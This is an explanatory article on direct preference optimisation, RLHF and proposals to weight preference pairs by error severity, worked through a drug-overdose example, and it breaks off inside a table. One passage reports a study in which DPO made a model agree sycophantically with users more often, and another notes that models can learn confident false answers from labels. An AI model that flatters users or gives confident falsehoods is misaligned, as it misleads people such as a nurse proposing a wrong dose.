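# Direct Preference Optimisation and Errors of Unequal Severity

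## Preference pairs, reward models and the cost of an error

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes language models on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve a result that developers had until then reached by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first ChatGPT. A DPO training pair records which response won but not how bad the losing response was, so a losing answer that could kill a patient is recorded in the same way as one with an awkward sentence. Researchers disagree about whether this matters and, if it does, at what stage of training to correct it. The disagreement is hard to follow without understanding RLHF, from which DPO takes its data, its model of human choice and its goal.

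### The language model as a policy

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose actions that earn reward. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Work on preferences usually treats the prompt as the situation and the complete response as one action, with a single reward for the whole response, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A policy in this sense is a probability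 distribution over responses to a prompt, written π(y | x) for a response y to a prompt x. Training moves probability from some responses to others but rarely reduces any to exactly zero, so a dangerous answer usually remains possible, and developers can only change how often it occurs.

A pretrained model does little but continue text. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on prompts paired with good responses. They use the same next-token loss as in pretraining but compute it only on the response tokens. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, needed roughly 10,000 such examples.

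Supervised fine-tuning shows the model responses to imitate but none to avoid. It also requires someone to write the ideal response. Xiao and Zhu point out that tone, style and ethical nuance are hard to put into examples, partly because people often cannot say precisely what they want. People find it easier to choose between two answers.

### Where preference pairs come from

To make a preference pair, a developer samples two responses to the same prompt, often from the fine-tuned model itself, and a judge picks the better one. The pair consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. The judge may be a paid labeller, a specialist, an ordinary user or another language model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers using a written principle. As of 2026, Lambert estimates that a human judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars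 per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but repeat the judge model's biases throughout the dataset.

"Chosen" means only that the judge preferred the response to the other one in the pair. Both responses may be wrong, and so may the judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is false. A medical assistant trained on such labels could learn to give confident false answers.

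Many labelling interfaces record more than which answer won. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but Lambert notes that it reduced the result to a binary signal before training its reward model. Other datasets begin with a separate score for each response. In UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, the highest-scoring response was paired with a random lower-scoring one. If the loss then uses only the order, it ignores the size of the gap. So developers have often had some measure of how much better one response was and discarded it, although a strong preference is not the same as a large harm.

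### The Bradley-Terry model

Judges disagree with one another, so a theory of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden numerical reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring response 1 to response 2 depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

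Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose one answer has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 judges in 100 will prefer the answer with the higher reward. If the difference is 3, the prediction rises to about 95 in 100. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73 in 100, because adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the difference.

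A Bradley-Terry reward scores a response relative to other responses to the same prompt, and is inferred from how consistently judges prefer one to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends the model because it yields a simple loss, but cautions against treating it as a full explanation of why preferences vary.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

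RLHF starts from the supervised model and adds three steps.

Developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs. The reward model is typically a copy of the supervised model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the judge's choice. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT.

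They then maximise that reward. The policy generates responses to another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Finally, developers apply a penalty during that same maximisation. A reward model is reliable only for text resembling the text in its training pairs. If the maximisation goes far enough, the policy drifts into responses that score well but are plainly bad. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and readable mathematical working that ends in a badly wrong answer. To limit this drift, developers subtract from the score a multiple of the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence between the policy and a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from which this stage began. The divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the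 logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere, and it grows large when the policy favours responses that the reference model hardly ever gives.

A small case shows the scale. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses, and training has moved the policy to 90 and 10 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The full objective is then to maximise

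average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. At β = 0.1 the shift in the example costs 0.037 units of reward, so it pays only if average reward rises by more than that. Rafailov and colleagues give a further reason for the penalty, which is that it preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. DPO pursues this same objective with one loss computed directly on the preference pairs, and so needs no separate reward model.

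### Severity and expected cost

The severity of an error is its cost, a number for the harm or loss the error would cause. The expected cost of a model's errors is the rate of each kind of error multiplied by its cost, summed over all kinds. The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

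A medical assistant's training data might include two preference pairs. In the first, a nurse asks for the dose of a drug. The chosen answer correctly says 5 mg, and the rejected answer says 50 mg. In the second, a patient asks how to store some tablets. Both answers are correct, but the rejected one is clumsily worded. Suppose the clumsy wording has a severity of 1 and the tenfold overdose a severity of 100. If a reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one in both pairs, its loss is 0.31 on each.

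The overdose is an ordinary kind of mistake. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children*, a medical review, describes dosing errors of tenfold or more caused by a misplaced decimal point. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, a study of error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit, five of the six identified decimal errors led to a tenfold infusion rate. One involved a pump set to 0.3 mL an hour instead of 0.03. Most medication errors do less harm. Expert panels in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* reviewed 368 prescribing errors among children and found evidence of harm from 40, with minor harm from 18, moderate harm from 21 and serious harm from one. An average over errors like these mostly reflects the mild ones.

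Now let two versions of the assistant each give 1,000 answers.

| | Clumsy answers | Overdoses | Total errors | Total cost | Expected cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.020 |
| Model B | 9 | 1 | 10 | 109 | 0.109 |

Model B makes half as many errors as model A but causes over five times as much damage. A developer who chose between them by error count alone would release B.

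The comparison uses a stipulated weight of 100 for an overdose. B is worse whenever an overdose counts for more than 11 clumsy sentences, so the conclusion would hold even if 100 were much too high. Published scales are less steep. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 specialist consultation cases and weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1 : 8 : 24. If the clumsy answer counts as mild and the overdose as severe, B's total is 33 and B is still worse. If the overdose counts only as moderate, B's total is 17 and B is better. Clumsy wording is arguably not a medical harm at all, which would widen the gap in severity again. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because the ranking of models stayed stable under small changes to them, not by measuring suffering.

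The study's results do show that the problem also occurs outside invented examples. Depending on the model, between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases contained a potentially severe error, and the study concludes that accuracy alone is not enough to establish safety. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. The overdose in the running example is the less common type, in which the answer recommends something harmful. That type is also much easier to picture as a rejected response.

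### Where the cost could enter

RLHF maximises average reward, so it accounts for severity only if the judges' choices reveal how much worse one error is than another. Suppose the judges reject the overdose and the clumsy sentence with equal consistency, 95 times in 100. The Bradley-Terry model then puts each rejected answer about 3 units of reward below its rival. For model B, eliminating the nine clumsy answers would raise average reward by 0.027, nine times the 0.003 gained by eliminating the overdose, even though the overdose accounts for 100 of the 109 units of cost.

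Proposals differ on where, if anywhere, the cost of an error should enter training. One view is that developers should train on rankings alone and rely on well-chosen pairs to make dangerous answers rare. Another is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight that rises with severity, so that the overdose pair has more influence on the model than the clumsy pair. Some researchers would instead require the model to prefer the correct dose to the overdose by a larger margin than it prefers good prose to bad. Others would handle cost separately from preference, training the policy to keep its average cost, or its average cost in the worst few per cent of cases (the conditional value at risk), below a set limit.

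## The case for training on rankings alone

The plain DPO loss contains no severity score, pair weight or offset. Developers who leave these out may still care about severity. They can argue that the loss takes little compute, that labellers already reveal a strong preference by agreeing with one another, and that the loss has the same optimum as RLHF, which takes only a few lines of algebra to check.

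### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt x, with the divergence written out as an average over responses, the quantity to maximise is

Σ_y π(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where π_ref is the reference model. Dividing by β and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

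Σ_y π(y | x) [ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y) / β ]

The bracket is the logarithm of π(y | x) divided by π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β). If that denominator were a probability distribution, the whole sum would be a KL divergence. Its values don't add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their total fixes that. The total is called the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

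and the division produces the distribution

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is at its minimum, zero, only when π and π* are identical. So the optimal policy is π*, which is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward / β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

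Suppose again that a reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses. If β is 0.1 and one response has a reward 0.22 higher, the optimal policy multiplies that response's odds by exp(2.2), or about 9, which gives it a probability of 90 per cent.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could hardly use it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid computing it. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

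r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Anyone who knew the optimal policy could therefore work out the reward, apart from a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

In the small example, the better response went from 50 to 90 per cent and the worse one from 50 to 10. The two terms are 0.1 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.059 and 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = −0.161. Their difference is 0.22, which matches the reward gap we started with, and the calculation did not need Z(x).

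What remains is to put the model in training in the place of the unknown optimum, and to adjust its weights until the judges' recorded choices are as probable as possible. The implicit reward of a response is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), and the margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is the average over all pairs of

−log σ(m)

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores.

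If a developer lowered the reward of every answer to a dangerous question by the same amount, the change would cancel along with Z(x), leaving the predicted preferences and the optimal policy unchanged. Severity can therefore affect the policy only through differences in reward between answers to the same question. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewriting the reward in terms of the policy loses nothing else. If the reference model gives every response some probability, then for any reward function there is a policy whose implicit reward differs from that function only by an amount fixed for each prompt.

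DPO matches RLHF exactly only if judges choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the pairs cover enough of the possible responses, and the policy can represent any distribution. A real network trained briefly on a few hundred thousand pairs matches RLHF only approximately.

### The gradient and the training loop

A training step follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small changes to the model's weights raise the loss fastest. The slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute:

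gradient = −β σ(−m) [ ∇ log π(chosen | x) − ∇ log π(rejected | x) ]

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, favouring the chosen response over the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) sets how strongly each pair affects the update. It equals the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards, so it is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

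| Margin m | Loss | Gradient factor |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weighting factor, the model's text could degenerate. The method raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, but every pair kept changing the model at full strength long after the model had learned it.

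The complete procedure is short:

1. Collect preference pairs with responses from the supervised model, or take an existing set.
2. Make two copies of the supervised model. Freeze one as the reference model and train the other. If the model that produced the responses is unavailable, fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses first.
3. For each pair in a batch, add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each response, once under the policy and once under the reference model.
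4. Subtract the reference model's total from the policy's and multiply by β, which gives two implicit rewards. Their difference is m.
5. Average −log σ(m) over the batch and update the policy's weights.
6. Repeat with new batches, usually for one pass through the data.

By default, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 and a β of 0.1.

In the RLHF objective, β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. In the DPO loss, β multiplies changes in log-probability to give the margin. To reach a margin of 1, the log-probabilities of the two responses must move apart by 10 nats (units of natural logarithm) if β is 0.1, but by only 0.2 nats if β is 5. A larger β therefore produces the same margin with a smaller change to the model.

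Values of β from different projects are not always comparable. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, gives a β of 25 for one stage and 0.1 for another. In the stage with the higher value, the developers divided each log-probability by the response's length. For two responses of 250 tokens each, a β of 25 with that division is equivalent to a β of 0.1 without it.

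### The overdose and the clumsy sentence

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio is zero and m is 0. The pair with the tenfold overdose and the pair with the clumsy sentence therefore have the same loss, 0.693, and the same gradient factor, 0.5.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, in both the overdose pair and the clumsy-sentence pair, the chosen response gains 2 nats and the rejected response loses 8. Each pair then has a margin of 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1.0, a loss of 0.313 and a factor of 0.269. These values would be the same even if the overdose were a thousand times as harmful as the clumsy sentence. The margin also doesn't show how the 10 nats divide between the responses, since it would still be 1.0 if the chosen response lost 2 nats and the rejected one lost 12.

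A defender of the plain loss can reply that a fall of 8 nats cuts a response's probability from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 300,000. If training makes overdoses that rare, it matters less that clumsy sentences became rare at the same rate.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO mainly against proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard algorithm for RLHF. They used three tasks and models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

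The sentiment task was the most controlled. GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the true reward, so the researchers could measure reward exactly. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed six pairs from each set. They did 22 training runs with different settings and plotted each method's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

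In the summarisation test, GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts by the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J with human-written ones. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). When human judges compared the two methods directly, they preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. On news articles, which neither method used in training, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

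The dialogue task used Pythia-2.8B and a set of 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 judged whether a new response was more helpful than the one people had originally chosen. DPO improved on the chosen responses and roughly matched a much more compute-intensive method, which generated 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO was weak because the only PPO model available came from a public source, and the researchers could find no setting at which it beat the base model.

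These results showed that DPO could compete with PPO on ordinary preferences. They provide little evidence about severe errors, because a win rate counts a response that could injure someone as one loss, the same as a response that loses narrowly.

### Where developers use DPO now

DPO has outlasted the models its inventors tested it on. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical components of post-training. Recent reports on open models support this, but they do not show how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google train theirs.

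In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) explain in unusual detail why they train the Allen Institute for AI's models with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model further on responses from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They then used the same kind of responses as the preferred answers in DPO, with answers from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones, and the average rose to 72.9. The idea behind these pairs, known as delta learning, is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is good enough to copy.

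DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. In the team's comparison, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 71.9, and adding DPO between the two stages gave an average of 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

In *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers put DPO in the same position and built on the same idea, with 150,000 pairs. The developers of Jais 2, a family of Arabic-centred models, used over 200,000 preference pairs. *Jais 2* (2026) notes that DPO needs no external reward model and reports that DPO improved instruction-following in English and Arabic.

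*Apertus 1.5* reverses the order and applies DPO after reinforcement learning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the developers used online DPO, in which the current policy generates new responses for every batch and a judge model scores them. The highest-scoring response is treated as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The 70-billion-parameter model first trained on a fixed set of pairs, because online DPO alone left it with short and brittle responses. *Apertus 1.5* reports that the preference stage raised the average benchmark score from 49.3 to 54.8 per cent in the smaller model and from 55.3 to 61.2 per cent in the larger one. Safety scores rose by 3.9 and 5.4 points respectively.

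Much of the benefit may come from fresh responses. In a separate test on the smaller model, before any reinforcement learning, DPO on the fixed pairs barely changed the score on an instruction-following benchmark, from 80.2 to 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1. However, online DPO needs a judge model running throughout training, so it loses some of DPO's original simplicity.

Some uses of DPO are much narrower. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes small models that transcribe text from images. Their developers used DPO mainly to stop them from producing degenerate text, by making such output the rejected response.

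### Cost and stability

In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute DPO's popularity to lower computing requirements and steadier training. RLHF with PPO needs the policy, the reference model, a reward model and usually a critic model, which estimates how much reward to expect. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model. With a fixed dataset, the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training, and a developer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them.

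DPO can take far less computing time than reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues report that a full set of DPO trial runs for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, covering several learning rates, took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per run. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the team later extended the best of these by another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The two stages did different jobs, so the figures don't compare two ways of reaching the same result, but they do show why developers who intend to use reinforcement learning anyway still use DPO.

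Training on rankings alone also saves the cost of scoring severity. At Lambert's per-judgement estimates, one severity score for each of 200,000 pairs would cost at least $200,000 from people and under $2,000 from a model. The expense is a serious objection only to human scores, since AI scores would be worth adding if they were accurate enough.

DPO's stability has exceptions too. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. When its developers first ran DPO, training converged but left the model less accurate. They attributed this to a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across the subnetworks and whose settings were meant for much higher learning rates. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 54 per cent of tokens had a different top-ranked subnetwork after DPO with the mechanism on, compared with 5 per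 cent with it off. Turning it off also removed the loss of accuracy. The same recipe had caused no such trouble in a model without a router.

Even a run that converges can go on too long. In the Olmo 3 experiments, scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and more data either did not help or lowered them. The team treated dataset size as another setting to tune.

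### Strength of preference in the agreement rate

The arguments so far do not answer the objection that a ranking leaves out how bad the rejected response was. The best reply starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If a share p of labellers prefer one response to the other, the model gives a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)) between them.

Suppose 99 labellers in 100 prefer the correct dose to the overdose, but only 60 in 100 prefer the well-written storage advice to the clumsy version. The reward gaps are then log(99) ≈ 4.6 and log(1.5) ≈ 0.41. The gap for the overdose is about 11 times as large, even though each labeller reported only a ranking.

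DPO can recover these gaps without being given them as numbers. Suppose the dataset includes every labeller's vote as a separate pair. The overdose then appears 99 times as the rejected response and once as the chosen one, because a labeller was careless or mistaken. At a margin of zero, each vote has a weight of 0.5, so the net push against the overdose is (99 − 1) × 0.5 = 49. The clumsy sentence is rejected 60 times and chosen 40 times, so the net push against it is (60 − 40) × 0.5 = 10.

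As the margin m grows, the 99 votes push it up less and the single dissenting vote pushes it down more. They balance at m = 4.6, where 99 × σ(−m) = σ(m). The votes on the clumsy sentence balance at m = 0.41, so the plain loss has a larger target margin for the pair on which labellers agree more.

Most datasets have only one label per pair. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the balance has to emerge across similar pairs. If labellers nearly always reject wrong doses but often disagree about style, the model is trained on consistent evidence about doses and conflicting evidence about style.

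The difference in margins can change which of two models scores higher. If labellers rejected both kinds of error equally often, average reward would favour model B (nine clumsy answers and one overdose) over model A (20 clumsy answers). With agreement rates of 60 per cent for clumsy answers and 99 per cent for the overdose, A's errors lower its total reward by 20 × 0.405 = 8.1 units, and B's lower its total by 9 × 0.405 + 4.6 = 8.2. A then scores slightly higher, which matches the ranking by harm.

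The win is narrow. B would come out ahead again if 98 labellers in 100, rather than 99, had rejected the overdose, because the overdose's reward gap would then be 3.9 and B's total would fall to 7.5. The argument also assumes that labellers agree more about more harmful errors, but they can be just as unanimous about a harmless spelling mistake.

β then magnifies the gaps. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.41 requires a relative change of about 4 nats, which cuts the odds of the clumsy answer against the good one by a factor of 58. A margin of 4.6 requires 46 nats and cuts the odds of the overdose by a factor of about 10^20. No developer trains for long enough to reach that second figure. As a description of where the loss is heading, though, it supports the claim that rankings alone can drive a widely rejected error almost to extinction.

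### Choosing the pairs

Developers can also account for severity without changing the loss function, by choosing which pairs to include in the training data. Someone worried about overdoses can write a thousand pairs about doses and leave out most of the pairs about style. Repeating one overdose pair ten times has nearly the same effect as multiplying its loss by ten, but a thousand different pairs should work better because they cover many drugs and many kinds of error.

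Liu and colleagues consider it a key limitation of DPO that the standard loss ignores how distinguishable the two responses in a pair are. Developers have found that they can handle much of this by choosing which pairs to train on. DharmaOCR's developers kept 49,170 pairs, about 21 per cent of their candidates, partly to remove pairs with troublesome reward margins. For the fixed dataset in Apertus 1.5, a judge model scored responses for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The developers used these scores to pair the best response to each prompt with the worst, but did not include them in the loss.

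Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection on their general chat model. Replacing an old set of preference pairs with new ones from better models and a better judge did not improve the average benchmark score (55.4 against 55.5). They suspected that the responses had all become too good, leaving little contrast within a pair. Adding responses from weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with delta-learning pairs raised it to 60.4. All of these gains came from the choice of pairs, with the loss unchanged.

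Contrast between paired responses does not always help. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) paired responses from a 4-billion-parameter model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. In six comparisons, the average change over seven benchmarks ranged from a gain of 1.64 per cent to a loss of 2.99 per cent.

A strong model and a weak one also differ in ways unrelated to quality, and DPO can learn those differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after its DPO stage. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. This habit could be dangerous in a medical assistant, since a nurse who suggests 50 mg needs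 to be told that the dose is wrong.

Developers also cannot count on more pairs about a subject to improve the model's performance in it. The Olmo 3 team found that adding coding prompts lowered scores on coding benchmarks. About a tenth of the prompts in the chat model's preference data concerned safety, yet DPO barely changed the safety score of the 7-billion-parameter version (89.5 to 89.9) and lowered that of the 32-billion-parameter version from 92.1 to 88.9. The same stage raised the larger model's score on a chat benchmark from 42.2 to 69.7. Developers can influence which errors become rare by choosing pairs, but they have to measure severe errors separately to find out whether it worked.

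## The case for weighting pairs by severity

Repeating a pair in the training data gives it more weight indirectly. Advocates of severity weighting would instead set each pair's weight explicitly, according to the harm its rejected response would cause. They object that plain DPO does not distinguish severe errors from minor ones. Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the same objection about models that describe images in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, where the standard loss gives an invented object no more weight than a wrong colour.

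### The weighted loss

Each pair receives a pair weight w, and the developer minimises the average over all pairs of

−w log σ(m)

If every weight is 1, this is plain DPO. The weight multiplies the pair's gradient as well.

Suppose the overdose pair has a weight of 100 and the clumsy-sentence pair a weight of 1. At the start of training the gradient factor σ(−m) is the same for both, so the overdose pair has 100 times as much influence on the model. Its influence shrinks as its margin grows, but at a margin of 5.3 it still equals the clumsy pair's influence at the start. Researchers disagree about whether the effect of the weighting lasts to the end of training.

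The argument for these weights is based on the expected severity of errors. The loss on a pair is never negative, and it is at least 0.693 whenever the margin is zero or below, meaning the model has failed to rank the pair correctly. The sum of the weighted losses, divided by 0.693, is therefore at least the combined severity of all the pairs the model gets wrong. Reducing the weighted loss lowers this upper bound on total severity, while reducing the plain loss lowers an upper bound on the number of mistakes. Model B, with its single overdose, did worse than model A on total severity. The bound applies only to rankings of the training pairs, so a model that ranks 5 mg above 50 mg can still sometimes tell a nurse 50 mg.

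Tying the weight to the rejected response rather than the prompt also matters. If 99 labellers in 100 reject the overdose, the hundredth has rejected the correct dose, which would harm nobody. If the 99 votes each have a weight of 100 and the other vote has a weight of 1, their gradients balance where 99 × 100 × σ(−m) = σ(m), at a margin m of log(9,900), or 9.2, compared with 4.6 in plain DPO. If the developer instead gave all 100 votes a weight of 100 because the question is about doses, the weights would cancel and the margin would return to 4.6. The pair would still have more influence than other pairs when their updates to the same parameters conflict.

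### What large weights cost

If 10 of 1,000 pairs are severe and have a weight of 100 each, while the other 990 have a weight of 1, the total weight is 1,000 + 990 = 1,990. The ten severe pairs then carry about half of the total weight, up from 1 per cent under equal weighting.

The price is noise. With fewer pairs doing most of the work, the average gradient depends more on the accidents of those few. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

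(Σ w)² / Σ w²

which is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give an equally noisy average, assuming that every pair's gradient is independent and equally noisy. In the example it is 1,990² / (10 × 100² + 990 × 1²), or about 39. The developer has paid for 1,000 pairs and has an average as noisy as one from 39.

| Weight of each severe pair | Severe pairs' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
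|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9% | 597 |
| 24 | 20% | 224 |
| 100 | 50% | 39 |

The weight of 24 is the ratio of severe to mild harm on the scale that Wu and colleagues used to score medical answers. It adds far less noise than a weight of 100, but it leaves the severe pairs with only a fifth of the influence.

Concentrating so much weight in ten pairs causes two practical problems. A single mislabelled pair among the ten would carry 5 per cent of the total weight, as much as 100 ordinary pairs. With DPO's original batch size of 64, about half of the batches would contain no severe pair, while in a batch that contained exactly one, that pair would carry 61 per cent of the weight. Training would therefore shift abruptly between ordinary pairs and a single overdose. Using larger batches or spreading severe pairs evenly across batches would help, but neither would add information about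 drugs that the ten pairs don't mention.

Researchers have mostly chosen much milder weights. *AgentHER* (2026), which relabels the recorded attempts of AI agents with new goals, uses exactly the weighted loss above, but its "severity weight" ranges only from 0.3 to 1.0. The weight's stated purpose is to reduce the influence of borderline relabelings, so it reflects doubt about the relabeling more than the harm an error would cause.

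There is some direct evidence on how strong a weight should be, although it comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation* (2026) multiplies the next-token loss by a weight that depends on how likely a case is to be critical. The weight runs from 0.75 for a non-critical case to 1.25 for a critical one in the mild setting, and from 0.25 to 1.75 in the strong setting. For every model tested, at least one weighted setting did better than unweighted fine-tuning, but this was an easy test to pass because each model was tried with three weighted settings. The intermediate setting gave the best trade-off, and the strong one could slightly lower overall performance. Even the strong setting counts a critical case only seven times as much as a non-critical one, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of a ratio of 100.

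### Severity inside the sigmoid

Xiao and colleagues' Hallucination Severity-Aware DPO (HSA-DPO) is the clearest attempt to put graded severity into DPO. It deals with vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't in them.

Xiao and colleagues first had GPT-4 and GPT-4V mark hallucinations sentence by sentence in a small set of responses. A sentence scores 0 if it has no hallucinations, 1 if it gets a minor detail wrong, 2 if the mistake is noticeable but leaves the scene understandable, and 3 if it changes the viewer's understanding of the scene. They then trained an open model to produce these annotations, and had another model, LLaVA, rewrite each faulty response without its hallucinations. The rewritten version became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. They estimate that 16,000 such pairs cost $600, compared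 with $4,800 for human annotation.

A response's severity score S is the average over its sentences. Averaging stops long responses from scoring higher just for having more sentences, but it also lets harmless sentences lower the score of a response with a serious error. A five-sentence response with one major error scores 3/5 = 0.6, while one with a minor error in every sentence scores 1.0, so five small slips count as worse than one error that changes the meaning of the scene. In the medical assistant example, a one-sentence answer recommending 50 mg would score 3. Adding four correct sentences about storage would lower the score to 0.6, although a patient who followed the answer would be in just as much danger. Scoring the response by its worst sentence would avoid this.

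The score does not multiply the loss. It goes inside the sigmoid, on the rejected response only:

−log σ( β [ log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − S log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) ] )

With S = 1, this is plain DPO. With S = 0.6, the rejected response has less influence, so the response with one major error in five sentences receives a weaker initial push than it would in plain DPO, which ignores severity.

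The placement also matters later in training. The score multiplies both the push on the rejected response and the measured fall in that response's probability, so the gradient factor shrinks sooner for a severe pair. Suppose again that β is 0.1, the chosen response has gained 2 nats and the rejected one has lost 8. The table gives the push on the rejected response (the gradient factor times any score or weight) at the start of training and at this point.

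| | Push at the start | Quantity inside the sigmoid later | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
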